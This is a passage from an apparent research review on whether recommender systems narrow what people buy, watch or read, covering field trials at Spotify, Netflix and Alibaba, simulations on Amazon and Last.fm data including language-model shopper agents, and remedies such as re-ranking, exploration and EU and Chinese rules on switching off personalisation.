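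The researchers also looked at listening that began in parts of the app the experiment had not changed, such as search or a user's own library.

| Effect of personalisation | Plays from the home screen | Plays from elsewhere in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts played per user | +56% | +10% |
| Variety of each listener's podcasts | −18% | −3% |
| Differences between listeners | +14% | No significant change |

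People therefore chose slightly differently even where nothing was being recommended. Holtz and colleagues suggest that personalised recommendations could affect users' preferences. A simpler explanation is that people found a podcast on the home screen, saved it, and later played the next episode from their library. Those choices would look unprompted in the data, although they began with a recommendation. The 3% fall in variety also comes from comparing only people who listened, so it may partly reflect differences in who listened.

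Whatever caused the differences between the groups, they shrank quickly in the weeks after the trial, and some disappeared. If the recommendations had caused a lasting change in taste, the differences should have persisted.

But the trial was a poor test of repeated exposure. Spotify fixed each person's ten podcasts in advance and didn't update them, and the row disappeared once a user had played or followed any podcast, so a feedback loop couldn't develop. The experiment measured how a first choice from a personalised list affects what people listen to over the next few days.

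### Older and newer algorithms

Large companies more often decide whether to replace one personalised algorithm with another than whether to personalise at all. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day experiment of this kind on 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received every improvement engineers made during the trial.

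The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share and adding up the results, so that a few dominant titles produce a high score. The improvements lowered this score by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Attention moved from the most popular 5% of titles to those in the middle of the ranking, while the least popular half barely gained. The average subscriber played 1.2% more distinct titles, twice the percentage increase in total plays. Playing more titles doesn't necessarily mean playing a wider range of genres.

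An older algorithm can thus concentrate consumption more than a newer one. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates the difference using a model of Netflix viewing. If Netflix went back to matrix factorisation, people would watch 4% less, and the variety of what they watched would drop considerably. Recommending popular titles would also reduce variety, and would cut viewing by 12%. Random recommendations would cut viewing by 16% and hardly increase variety. These are predictions rather than experimental results, although the researchers checked the model against a randomised trial. They suggest that a shop's recommender today may not have the same effects as the standard collaborative filtering Lee and Hosanagar studied in 2013.

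The table compares the trials by what the other group saw.

| Company | Recommendations compared with | Length | All users together | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian retailer | None | Two weeks | Purchases more concentrated | No consistent change in range |
| Alibaba | Popular products | Seven hours | Displayed products less concentrated | More clicks and purchases from the homepage |
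| Wayfair | Bestsellers | Two years | Small sellers more visible | Fewer returns, more repeat purchases |
| Spotify | Podcasts popular with similar users | Two weeks | Listeners less alike | Narrower range |
| Netflix | An older version | 60 days | Plays less concentrated | Slightly more titles |

The results for all users together conflict much less once we account for what the recommendations were compared with. Recommendations concentrated sales when the alternative was an empty space, and spread attention when the alternative was a list of popular products. Fleder and Hosanagar's simulation had produced the same pattern. The results for individuals are harder to reconcile. Only the Canadian and Spotify trials measured the range of categories each person chose from, and they differed in product, algorithm, comparison and method of measurement, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

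### What the trials leave untested

An echo chamber should take time to form, but all the trials except Wayfair's lasted two months or less. Short trials can also miss what the recommender learns. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a short-video app that, between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week, promoted videos of celebrities telling viewers to get some sleep. Late-night use rose by 15% and total use by 2% among the people due to see the videos. Both stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

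Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the app had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. The campaign gave the recommender new evidence of their interest, and the system kept recommending similar videos afterwards. A trial that ended with the campaign would not have measured this later effect.

This result also makes lasting changes in behaviour harder to interpret. If people keep watching more celebrity videos after a trial, they may have come to like them more, or the recommender may have detected an existing interest and be showing them more of these videos. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give both groups identical recommendations after the trial and see whether the groups still chose differently.

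Another problem is that the groups in a trial often share one recommender. If it learns from everyone's clicks, the choices of people who get personal recommendations also affect what it shows the others, which shrinks the difference between the groups. A shop could avoid this by training a separate copy of the model on each group's data, but each copy would have less to learn from, so this would suit only very large shops.

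The most important gap is that these trials recorded what people chose, but none asked or tested whether they had come to like different things. The newest trials also come from video services rather than shops. Wayfair's two years of data could partly fill this gap for shopping. Korganbekova and Zuber had records of clicks and scrolling for both groups, so researchers could compare what customers in each group looked for on arriving at the site after seeing different lists for a year or more. This would mainly show changes in taste within a category, such as whether a person who first clicked on a blue chair had become more attached to blue. Wayfair ignored what customers had browsed in other categories when it ordered a list of chairs, so the trial provides little evidence on whether personalisation keeps people from exploring other categories.

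## What simulations on purchase data add

Most of the randomised trials ended within two months, and each compared only a few recommenders. No public log shows the same shoppers over the same years under different recommenders, because each shopper lives through those years only once, with whatever system the shop is running. A simulation can replay the same two years many times and change one thing on each run. *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), makes this case for simulation, arguing that studies of real platforms tend to capture a snapshot and ignore feedback loops. It adds that every available method has severe limitations.

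Many of the simulations described so far used invented users or film ratings, but two from 2026 start from Amazon records. One simulates shoppers' decisions with a formula, and the other with a language model.

### Replaying two years of shopping

Barlacchi and colleagues began with the Amazon purchase histories of 5,027 American volunteers and kept those who were active in at least three months of each year, which left 1,021 shoppers and 1,448 items. The items appear to be kinds of product, such as coffee, rather than particular brands, since the full dataset contains 939,082 products in 1,871 categories. If so, buying a new brand of coffee counts as buying coffee again. The researchers also used the listening histories of 366 people on the music site Last.fm, covering 9,254 artists.

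The simulation trains and tests the recommender on the first six months of real data, then simulates 24 months of purchases, one day at a time. Each shopper buys the same number of items on the same days as in the real data, but the simulation determines which items. For each purchase, the shopper either takes something from a list of 20 recommendations or chooses independently. The probability of taking a recommendation is called the adoption rate. At the end of every month, the recommender retrains on data that include the simulated purchases.

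The researchers tested eight recommenders at adoption rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, and ran each combination five times. The recommenders included a simple method that links items consumed by the same people (ItemKNN), a form of matrix factorisation (BPR) and several neural networks. Two of them also used details such as a shopper's age or a product's category.

### Even purchases can still be narrow

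As described earlier, people with higher adoption rates generally ended with lower individual Gini coefficients, especially in music. But the coefficient covers only products a person has bought, so it can fall even when someone buys fewer kinds of product. Suppose Ana makes 60 purchases. Without recommendations, she buys coffee 20 times and 20 other things twice each, which gives a coefficient of 0.29. If she buys only what is recommended, and that is ten things six times each, her coefficient is 0. By this measure her shopping is now perfectly diverse, although she buys 10 kinds of product instead of 21.

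The result was similar on Last.fm with SpectralCF, one of the neural recommenders. Listening became more even, but hardly any item gained new listeners. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore interpret the change as people redistributing their attention among music they already played.

The effect on the whole shop was larger. With SpectralCF, the collective Gini coefficient of Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody took recommendations to 0.95 when everybody took only recommendations. BPR and DCN-V2, another neural recommender, also concentrated purchases sharply. With each of these three recommenders, the average overlap between two shoppers' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, no recommender increased the overlap by more than about 15%.

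However, these three recommenders covered little of the Amazon catalogue even before the simulated loop began. In tests on the initial data, SpectralCF covered 1.7% of it, or about 25 items. DCN-V2 covered 4% and BPR 7%, while the other five covered between 39% and 71%. If shoppers divided all their purchases equally among 25 of the 1,448 items, the collective Gini coefficient would be 0.98 without any retraining. On Last.fm, SpectralCF covered 57% of the catalogue and left the spread of listeners across items almost unchanged.

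Much of the concentration on Amazon may therefore come from a few algorithms that suited the data badly, rather than from the feedback loop. At high adoption rates, concentration also rose quickly and then slowed, which fits this explanation if purchases from a short list gradually outweighed the initial data. To measure the loop's effect, the researchers could follow Chaney and colleagues and compare each recommender trained once with the version retrained every month. SGL, the most accurate recommender on one standard measure, also covered the most of the Amazon catalogue, so greater accuracy didn't require a narrower list.

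The results for individuals depend on the set-up as well. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) had used the same source of Amazon data, but with 2,191 shoppers, a different mix of recommenders and a shorter training window. Going from no adoption to full adoption lowered the individual Gini coefficient by 11% to 35%, and they concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. Most of the change came from medium and heavy buyers, while light buyers' purchases hardly changed.

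The 2025 paper presents this as confirmation of Lee and Hosanagar's field trial, but that trial found no reliable change in how many kinds of product each person bought across the whole shop.

### Narrowing without a recommender

Four months later, Barlacchi and colleagues called the gain in individual diversity illusory, because diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. They attributed the fall to the feedback loop, but the loop can't explain why diversity fell at a similar pace among shoppers who never took a recommendation.

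The way simulated shoppers choose for themselves is a more likely cause. For each independent choice, the simulation first builds a set of options that is 40% popular items, 40% items the shopper has often bought before, and 20% random items she has never bought. This approach comes from an earlier paper, *Simulating the Impact of Recommender Systems*, in which Hazrati, Elahi and Ricci simulated people's choices month by month from real data.

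The shopper is then more likely to pick items that sell well across the shop. Leaving out random noise and a bonus for rare items, an item that the shop has sold s times gets a weight of

(1 + s)^(G/τ)

G is the shopper's own Gini coefficient, and τ is higher for people who explore more.

Suppose τ is 1 and Ana has ten options: four bestsellers with 1,000 sales each, four old favourites with 100 each, and two unfamiliar items with 10 each. She picks an unfamiliar item 3.8% of the time if her Gini coefficient is 0.5, but only 1.7% of the time if it is 0.7. Uneven purchases therefore make her next purchases more uneven, even without a recommender. The simulation uses her Gini coefficient both to generate her behaviour and to measure whether she has narrowed.

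The formula doesn't account for how much Ana likes an item. Her history affects which old favourites are among her options and how strongly popularity attracts her, but a tent and a frying pan with equal sales get equal weight. The simulation can show purchases becoming more concentrated but not an echo chamber, because the shoppers have no separate interests for exposure to strengthen.

Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera, in *From Monolith to Mosaic*, criticise simulations that give all users the same choice model, because real people decide in different ways. The simulated shoppers here differ in their histories and willingness to explore, but all choose by the same formula. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its model leaves out price sensitivity, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

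The formula can't be the whole explanation either, because purchases still became less even at full adoption, when nobody uses it. The simplest cause common to all the runs is that the researchers calculated the Gini coefficient over a growing purchase history. The shopper in the earlier example, who buys coffee and one new product every month, would reach 0.46 after two years without changing her behaviour.

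Two causes may also happen to produce similar curves, with the formula favouring a few items at zero adoption and the recommender doing so at full adoption. The researchers could check this by calculating the coefficient separately for each block of, say, 20 purchases. If it stayed level from block to block, the apparent narrowing would come from the measure. If it rose only when people took recommendations, the feedback loop would be a much better explanation.

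### Shoppers played by a language model

Yang and colleagues replaced the formula with a language model in a simulation called RecLoop. It covers 4,905 Amazon customers who reviewed office products and 19,412 who reviewed toys and games. For each customer, a language model writes a first-person profile from their past purchases and reviews. An agent running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, then plays the customer.

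In each of 15 cycles, the recommender shows each agent five products. The agent picks one and gives a reason, and the recommender retrains on all the agents' choices. Each agent remembers its choices from the last five cycles and revises its profile every five cycles. Its interests could therefore grow stronger, unlike those of the shoppers in the Amazon replay. But the researchers measured only what the recommenders showed, not how the profiles changed.

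The simulations compared two kinds of recommender. SASRec and Mamba4Rec are conventional sequential systems, which use the order of a customer's past choices to score individual products. TIGER and OneRec are generative recommenders, which produce the codes that stand for products.

By the end of the simulations, the recommendations covered a less varied mix of categories for almost every combination of recommender, dataset and category level. The conventional systems narrowed fastest in the early cycles. OneRec was the exception for toys, where its entropy across the most detailed categories rose by about 50%, but it started from a narrow mix. A list of five products can contain at most five categories, so if the researchers averaged entropy over users, as their formula specifies, OneRec's first lists were on average no more varied than an even mix of 2.8 categories.

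The table shows how much users' lists overlapped and how unevenly each system spread exposure over products.

| | SASRec | Mamba4Rec | TIGER | OneRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Conventional | Conventional | Generative | Generative |
| Overlap between users, office products, last cycle | 22.3% | 13.8% | 10.8% | 6.4% |
| Overlap between users, toys, last cycle | 5.0% | 3.7% | 1.4% | 5.7% |
| Gini coefficient of exposure, toys, first cycle | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.933 | 0.903 |
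| Gini coefficient of exposure, toys, last cycle | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.970 | 0.916 |

For office products, the generative systems kept users' lists more distinct. By the end, two typical SASRec users had about 1.8 of their five products in common, compared with 0.6 for OneRec. But for toys, OneRec finished with more overlap than any other system.

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to information cocoons. This fairly describes how quickly most of their measures worsened, but the final levels are more mixed. TIGER's exposure for toys was more concentrated in the first cycle than SASRec's was in the last. Mamba4Rec, a conventional system, finished with exposure as concentrated as if it had shown about 2,900 toys equally often and no others, compared with about 360 for TIGER.

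The codes show that TIGER's choice of broad product groups narrowed. Its ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of its office recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last.

TIGER used fewer different codes for office products when the researchers based the codes on customers' behaviour instead of product descriptions. Their explanation is that popular products, and products that the same people buy, get similar codes, which gives the feedback loop a cluster to reinforce. But OneRec's results for office products were nearly the same with both kinds of code, so behavioural codes don't always make narrowing worse.

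Model size made a clearer difference. The researchers ran three sizes of OneRec on toy purchases, with 256 codes available at each of three positions. After 15 cycles, the version with 3 billion parameters still used 129, 241 and 233 codes at the three positions, while the version with 0.5 billion used 63, 119 and 70. A larger model may be able to keep using rare codes even as its training data become concentrated. However, the difference was weaker for office products, and the researchers ran each set-up only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

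### One product from every list

RecLoop's agents have to pick one of the five products in every cycle and can't ignore the list, search for something else or leave. In the shopping logs that Zhang and colleagues studied, users clicked about once every four lists, so RecLoop's agents respond about four times as often as real shoppers.

Suppose Ana wants a stapler and the shop shows her five packs of pens. A real shopper would scroll past or search, but her agent has to choose one. The recommender then treats the choice as evidence that she likes pens. The choice also goes into the agent's memory, so the next revision of its profile may describe her as someone who enjoys stationery. By the last cycle, the agent has added 15 choices to a history that averaged about nine real ones for toy customers and eleven for office customers. Most of the evidence about Ana's interests therefore comes from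 choices her agent was forced to make.

This rule probably makes narrowing look faster than it would be in a shop. It could also distort the comparison between recommenders. A system that shows people five unsuitable products gets the same number of positive responses as one that shows them five good ones, so a poor recommender can't learn from users ignoring its suggestions.

The order of the list may matter too. *Temporal-Aware User Behaviour Simulation with Large Language Models for Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that language-model agents' choices depended heavily on an item's position. Telling the agents that the order was random reduced the effect. Real shoppers also favour items near the top, but if RecLoop's agents do so more strongly, they will tend to choose whatever the recommender already ranks highest and so reinforce its ranking.

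Letting the agents refuse recommendations would help, but they might still accept too many. *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated users accepted unrealistically many recommendations and favoured popular items. In *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that making simulated users more active led them to accept items that didn't match their tastes so that they could keep browsing.

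*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 sales conversations at a Chinese matchmaking service. At several points in a conversation, a language model read everything up to that point and wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never paid, 25% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages were much closer to the real ones.

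Chen then told the model that customers could be uninterested or impatient. This greatly reduced the average error, but the model still couldn't predict which customers would lose interest, and it now made some eventual buyers too reluctant. A sales chat is very different from a list of products, but a simulated shopper also has to turn down the right things, and allowing the model to refuse isn't enough to make it do so accurately.

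### How closely the agents match real people

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, tested language models on 31,865 real Amazon shopping sessions. The best model that relied on instructions alone predicted a shopper's exact next action 11.9% of the time, given everything the shopper had seen and done so far. A smaller model trained on real sessions reached 17.3%.

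Newer systems do much better, but they also learn from real behaviour. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that tracks a shopper's beliefs, doubts and intentions, and checks possible actions with a model trained on real shopping sessions. It predicted the exact next action 31% and 41% of the time on two American datasets and 54% of the time on Taobao logs. An agent given only instructions did so just 6% to 7% of the time on the American datasets. The agent was especially bad at predicting when people would leave, scoring 0.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed departures and false alarms. In full simulated sessions on Taobao, its purchase rate was about ten times as far from the real one as ShopMind's.

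RecLoop's agents also rely on instructions, but these percentages don't show how accurate those agents are. Predicting someone's next click anywhere on a page is much harder than predicting which of five products they'll pick, where a random guess is right 20% of the time. Yang and colleagues say they didn't calibrate their agents against real behaviour. They could test the agents by holding back each customer's last real purchase, mixing it with four other products, and counting how often the agent picks it.

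A simulation can also be useful without predicting individuals well, if the errors cancel out across the group. *TwinStore* (Lee, 2026) describes simulated shoppers for physical stores, calibrated with real receipts. On a measure of divergence, the mix of categories they bought differed from that of real households by 0.017 to 0.018, while the households' own mix varied by 0.012 over time. The developer was testing his own software, but the result suggests that calibration can make simulated shoppers realistic as a group.

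Errors are less likely to cancel out if all the agents have the same bias. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) summarises early evidence that language models choose more uniformly than people do and can concentrate demand on a few products. All of RecLoop's agents run on the same model, so some of the growing overlap between users may reflect that model's preferences. Each choice also trains the next recommender, which could amplify a small shared preference. To estimate this effect, the researchers could repeat the simulation with agents that pick at random from the five products, since any narrowing that remained couldn't come from the language model.

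A more demanding test would simulate one of the randomised trials and check whether the agents respond as real customers did. In the Alibaba trial, for example, customers clicked on 1.1% of displayed products without personalisation and 4.5% with it. Under RecLoop's current rules, the agents would choose 20% of the products in both cases, because they have to pick one from every list of five.

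## Ways to reduce narrowing, and what they cost

A shop that wants Ana to see more than camping gear can rearrange her list just before showing it, change how the recommender learns from her clicks, pick better moments to offer something different, or let her adjust the system herself. Most of these changes risk losing some clicks in the short run, because each unfamiliar product takes the place of one that scored higher.

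### Rearranging the finished list

Re-ranking leaves the recommender's scores alone and changes only which high-scoring items make the list. The classic method is maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and text summaries. It fills the list one place at a time, and each time it adds the candidate with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × similarity to the closest item already on the list

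The shop sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1, only relevance counts, and lower values give more weight to variety. Suppose Ana's list starts with a tent and λ is 0.7.

| Candidate for the second place | Predicted relevance | Similarity to the tent | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another tent | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.290 |
| Camping stove | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.310 |
| Saucepan | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.285 |

The stove takes the place, which lowers predicted relevance by 0.10. The second tent would take it if λ were 0.9, and the saucepan would if λ were 0.5, which would lower predicted relevance by 0.35.

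MMR compares products only with others in the current list, so Ana could get the same mix of tent, stove and saucepan every day. The shop could subtract a further penalty for similarity to products in her recent history. Suppose that similarity is 0.95 for the second tent, 0.9 for the stove and 0.2 for the saucepan, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. The scores become 0.10, 0.13 and 0.245, so the saucepan ranks first. But this penalty lowers the scores of the products that her history suggests she wants. It would also push coffee down the list for someone who buys it every month.

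Xu and colleagues tested MMR on film ratings from MovieLens and electronics ratings from Amazon. They divided each dataset into three periods, trained three recommenders, and measured how much the content diversity of each user's ten recommendations changed from the first period. On average across their published results, MMR reduced this change by only 1.6% and lowered recommendation accuracy by 1%. A lower λ might have reduced the change more, but also lowered accuracy more.

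### Exploration and new products

Re-ranking can choose only from products the recommender already rates fairly highly. Exploration gives other products a chance to collect clicks. In the earlier example with fixed tastes, splitting a tenth of exposure evenly kept cookware at about 23% of what Ana saw instead of 3%. The shop would lose about 4 clicks per 1,000 showings.

Exploring loses so little here because Ana likes cookware almost as much as camping gear. A product picked at random from a catalogue of billions would hardly ever suit her, so a real shop has to explore more selectively. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Information Cocoons*, suggest treating the balance as a search through a tree, where the system goes deeper into a branch to follow an existing interest or moves across to other branches to explore. From tents, it might go deeper into lightweight tents or across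 to fishing rods.

If exposure changes tastes, exploration may only slow the narrowing. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, interests drifted even when the system chose at random from a fixed set of items, so the researchers also tried adding new items. They started with 100 items and showed five at a time for 10,000 rounds. The catalogue grew to 600 items in one version and 50,100 in another.

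Random choice and UCB, which tries every new item first, more or less stopped the drift even with the slower growth. Thompson sampling did so only with the faster growth. The two "oracle" systems, which were given either the user's interests or how quickly those interests would change, let interests drift at both growth rates because their selection rules didn't lead them to try most of the new items.

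At the faster rate, the system gains as many new items each round as it shows, so it never has to repeat one. A large shop might manage that with individual products, but it can't keep inventing new kinds of product. Items in the model are also unrelated, so a growing interest in one tent has no effect on interest in the next. If each tent made Ana a little keener on camping gear in general, a steady supply of new tents would strengthen that interest instead of limiting it.

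### Correcting for what the shop chose to show

A recommender can also correct for its own influence on the data. The simplest method, inverse propensity scoring, divides each click by the probability that the user would see the item. Suppose the shop shows Ana 900 camping products and 100 pieces of cookware, and she clicks on 108 of the camping products and 10 of the pieces of cookware. Dividing her clicks by 0.9 and 0.1 gives 120 and 100, the same ratio as her click rates of 12% and 10%.

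The correction becomes unreliable for products the shop rarely shows. If a product had a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, one click made out of curiosity would count as 1,000 clicks. The correction can't help with products that had no chance of appearing, because they have no clicks.

Xu and colleagues instead consider what the system would recommend if the user's history had been different. For each prediction, their method creates nine alternative histories. In some, the user disliked an item she actually liked. In others, she ignored the recommended item and liked the one least similar to it. The final score gives the real history a weight of 30% and the nine alternatives a combined weight of 70%.

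Suppose Ana's real history gives a tent a score of 0.70 and a frying pan 0.50, while the alternatives give them 0.50 and 0.60 on average. The tent's final score is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.50, or 0.56, and the pan's is 0.57, which moves the pan just ahead of the tent.

The published results allow a comparison of the three methods. These figures are averages over three recommenders and two later periods.

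| Method | Reduction in the change in diversity, films | Reduction, electronics |
|---|---|---|
| MMR | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Inverse propensity scoring | 7.7% | −1.6% (the change grew) |
| Alternative histories | 10.0% | 4.4% |

Alternative histories did best, and accuracy rose by about 1% on average. But the gain depended heavily on the recommender, and with one of the three it was below 0.5% in every test.

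The published figures also give the size of each change in diversity but not its direction, so a smaller change is an improvement only if diversity was falling. The researchers trained the recommenders separately on each period's data, so distances between items may have changed because the embeddings did. Nobody responded to the new recommendations, so these tests can't show whether the method would interrupt a feedback loop.

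Alternative histories may also not correct for the recommender's influence. The method assumes that Ana would have liked the least similar product, whatever it was. That pushes her recommendations towards variety, but it isn't an estimate of what she would have chosen without the recommender.

### Teaching the system that people get bored

Ordinary recommenders aim for the next click. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total over many steps, so it can accept a slightly worse suggestion now if that keeps the user interested for longer. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, used this to make repetition costly. Their system estimates a user's satisfaction with an item as

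satisfaction = interest / (1 + boredom)

Each item a user has already seen in the session adds to their boredom with a new item, and recent or similar items add more. Ignoring differences in how easily people tire, each adds e^(−time × distance), where time is the number of steps since the user saw it and distance is how much it differs from the new item. Suppose Ana saw one tent a step ago and another five steps ago, and a third tent is at a distance of 0.2 from both. Her boredom with the third tent is e^−0.2 + e^−1, or 1.19, which cuts an interest of 0.8 to a satisfaction of 0.37. For a saucepan at a distance of 1.0 from both tents, boredom is 0.37, so an interest of 0.6 gives a satisfaction of 0.44. The system therefore shows her the saucepan, although she likes tents more.

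To check whether repetition lowers satisfaction, Gao and colleagues examined 34 million video views by 7,176 Kuaishou users over a week in August 2020. The more videos with the same tag people had watched within an hour, the smaller the share of each video they watched and the less time they spent in its comments. This is consistent with boredom, but part of the pattern is arithmetic, because someone who watches 50 videos in an hour can spend at most 72 seconds on each on average. People who skim will therefore appear in the high-repetition group whether or not they are bored.

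The researchers then tested the system on simulated users, including some built to imitate Taobao shoppers. These users left when recommendations became too repetitive. In the main video test, they left as soon as a video shared a category with the one before. The system produced more total satisfaction per session than both simpler recommenders and a version without the boredom formula. But when the researchers made users very easily bored, the advantage disappeared, and simpler recommenders sometimes did better.

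*LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (Xia, Peng and Wang, 2026) describes a newer system that divides the work between two models. A small language model chooses the next categories to show based on those the user has recently seen, and a reinforcement learning model picks items within them. After each session, the language model writes a short note on what worked. Later prompts include three of these notes, mostly from sessions that went well.

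Xia and colleagues tested the system in simulations built from two Kuaishou datasets. Sessions lasted at most 20 steps, and the simulator shortened them whenever consecutive lists repeated a category. The table compares the system's results on one dataset, KuaiRec, with those of a standard reinforcement-learning method (TD3) and a method that directly rewards variety (DNaIR). The last column is a simple calculation of what each would have earned if every session had lasted 20 steps.

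| System | Steps per session | Reward per step | Total reward | Total if all sessions lasted 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 0.637 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| DNaIR | 13.1 | 0.710 | 9.2 | 14.2 |
| TD3 | 11.0 | 0.800 | 8.8 | 16.0 |

The new system earned 20% less reward per step than TD3, and its total reward was higher only because its sessions lasted longer. On the other dataset, it matched DNaIR's reward per step and earned a 25% higher total, again because of longer sessions. Its advantage therefore depends on how strongly real people react to repetition, which the researchers assumed when they set up the simulator.

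The assumption that people get bored with similar items is riskier for a shop than for a video app. A shopper choosing a tent may want to compare ten tents, and is more likely to leave if the shop starts showing her saucepans. A shop would need to measure boredom in its own customers, separately for browsing and buying, before training a recommender to avoid it.

### Choosing the moment

Field experiments on recommendations have rarely tested remedies for narrowing. Of the 12 earlier studies listed in the online appendix to *Ephemeral State-Dependent Recommendation for Digital Content* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), only one tested greater variety on a company's real customers. Shi, Liu and colleagues ran their own experiment on a leading e-book platform to test whether variety works better at some times than at others.

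The researchers classified readers as in "fixation" if they had stuck to one genre over the past seven days, and in "foraging" if they had sampled several. The platform randomly assigned readers to six groups of about 18,000, with 108,158 observations in all. The table shows effects relative to the first group, with reading rates in percentage points.

| What the platform recommended | Reading rate | Payments |
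|---|---|---|
| Genres the reader had read in the past three months | Comparison group | Comparison group |
| Genres the reader hadn't read in the past three months | −1.8 | Lower |
| Genres from the past week | +0.5 | No clear change |
| Genres other than the past week's | −0.5 | Lower |
| Other genres during fixation, the same genres during foraging | +1.4 | Slightly higher, on weak evidence |
| The same genre during fixation, other genres during foraging | +2.8 | Higher |

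Offering everyone something different reduced both reading and payments, but offering it only to readers who were already sampling several genres raised both the most. The result held when the researchers excluded people who had read only one book that week, since they could have sampled several genres only if that book belonged to more than one.

The effect of timing is harder to interpret than it looks. The two adaptive schemes combine the same treatments as the two fixed schemes based on the past week. For example, the fixed scheme that always repeats the past week's genres and the more successful adaptive scheme both give readers in fixation their usual genre. If the schemes differed only in how they combine these treatments, the two pairs should have the same average effect on a first recommendation, but the fixed pair averages about zero and the adaptive pair 2.1 points.

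Over several days, recommendations could change readers' states, which could separate the averages. But the appendix shows a similar gap in readers' initial reactions, so the groups may have differed in some way besides the match between recommendation and state. The loss from always recommending unfamiliar genres doesn't depend on how this gap is explained, because it comes from directly comparing two groups.

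The most profitable scheme also doesn't broaden the recommendations for readers with the narrowest recent habits. In a sample of 1,294 readers taken beforehand, the median reader read one genre in a week, so at least half would have received more of what they were already reading. The published effects cover reading and paying, but not how many genres people went on to read. A shop could use this scheme to sell more without widening Ana's interests beyond camping.

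### Letting users adjust their interests

Another option is to show users what the system has inferred about them and let them change it. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (Liu, Shivaram and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 102 Americans in late 2021. Everyone voted 30 political news articles up or down, and the recommender learned from each vote. Half also had sliders for 11 topics, which showed how much of each topic the system was recommending and from which political side. Moving a slider changed the recommendations immediately.

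Liu and colleagues scored each article from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and measured extremeness as the distance from zero. Among people whose recommendations started out moderately or very extreme, those with sliders reduced that distance by about 0.4, and those without hardly changed it. But people who started with the least extreme recommendations tended to make them more extreme when they had sliders.

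Diversity, measured as the entropy of the five political positions on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without. Many users moved their recommendations towards the centre and then got mostly centrist articles. But the sliders limited the loss of diversity for people whose recommendations started out moderately diverse.

People with sliders said they had learned more about how recommenders work, but they enjoyed the system less. The researchers suggest this was because the controls took effort, or because people used them to explore articles they found less agreeable. People without sliders at first agreed that they had seen a diverse set of articles, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of what the system had shown them.

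A shop could offer Ana sliders for camping gear, cookware and novels, but this study is weak evidence of how she would use them. The study measured the diversity of political positions rather than topics, and the session lasted about an hour. Shoppers also have less reason than news readers to think they ought to see a balanced selection. Controls like these are probably most useful for correcting mistakes, such as a shop that keeps recommending prams long after the baby has outgrown them.

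### Switching off personalisation

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means using personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The rule applies to platforms that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including shops such as Amazon, Zalando and Temu.

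China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, also cover smaller services. Article 17 requires providers to offer either recommendations that don't target personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendations off. Providers must also let users choose or delete the personal tags the system uses. Article 12 encourages providers to remove duplicates and space out similar content, which is a form of re-ranking.

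Neither right guarantees a more varied list, because a shop can replace personal recommendations with bestsellers. When Alibaba stopped using personal data to choose homepage recommendations for some customers in an experiment, what they saw became far more concentrated on popular products. Their clicks and spending also fell sharply, so shops have little reason to make switching off personalisation attractive. People who choose to switch it off may respond differently from these customers, whom Alibaba picked at random.

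The effect also depends on what replaces the personal feed. New arrivals or a rotating selection from every department would satisfy the EU rule as well as a bestseller list would, and would show Ana more kinds of product, though fewer that she wanted. The Chinese rules let users delete a single tag, which is a more precise remedy. Ana could remove "camping" and keep the recommendations she finds useful, but if the shop keeps learning from her clicks, the next tent she looks at could bring the tag back.
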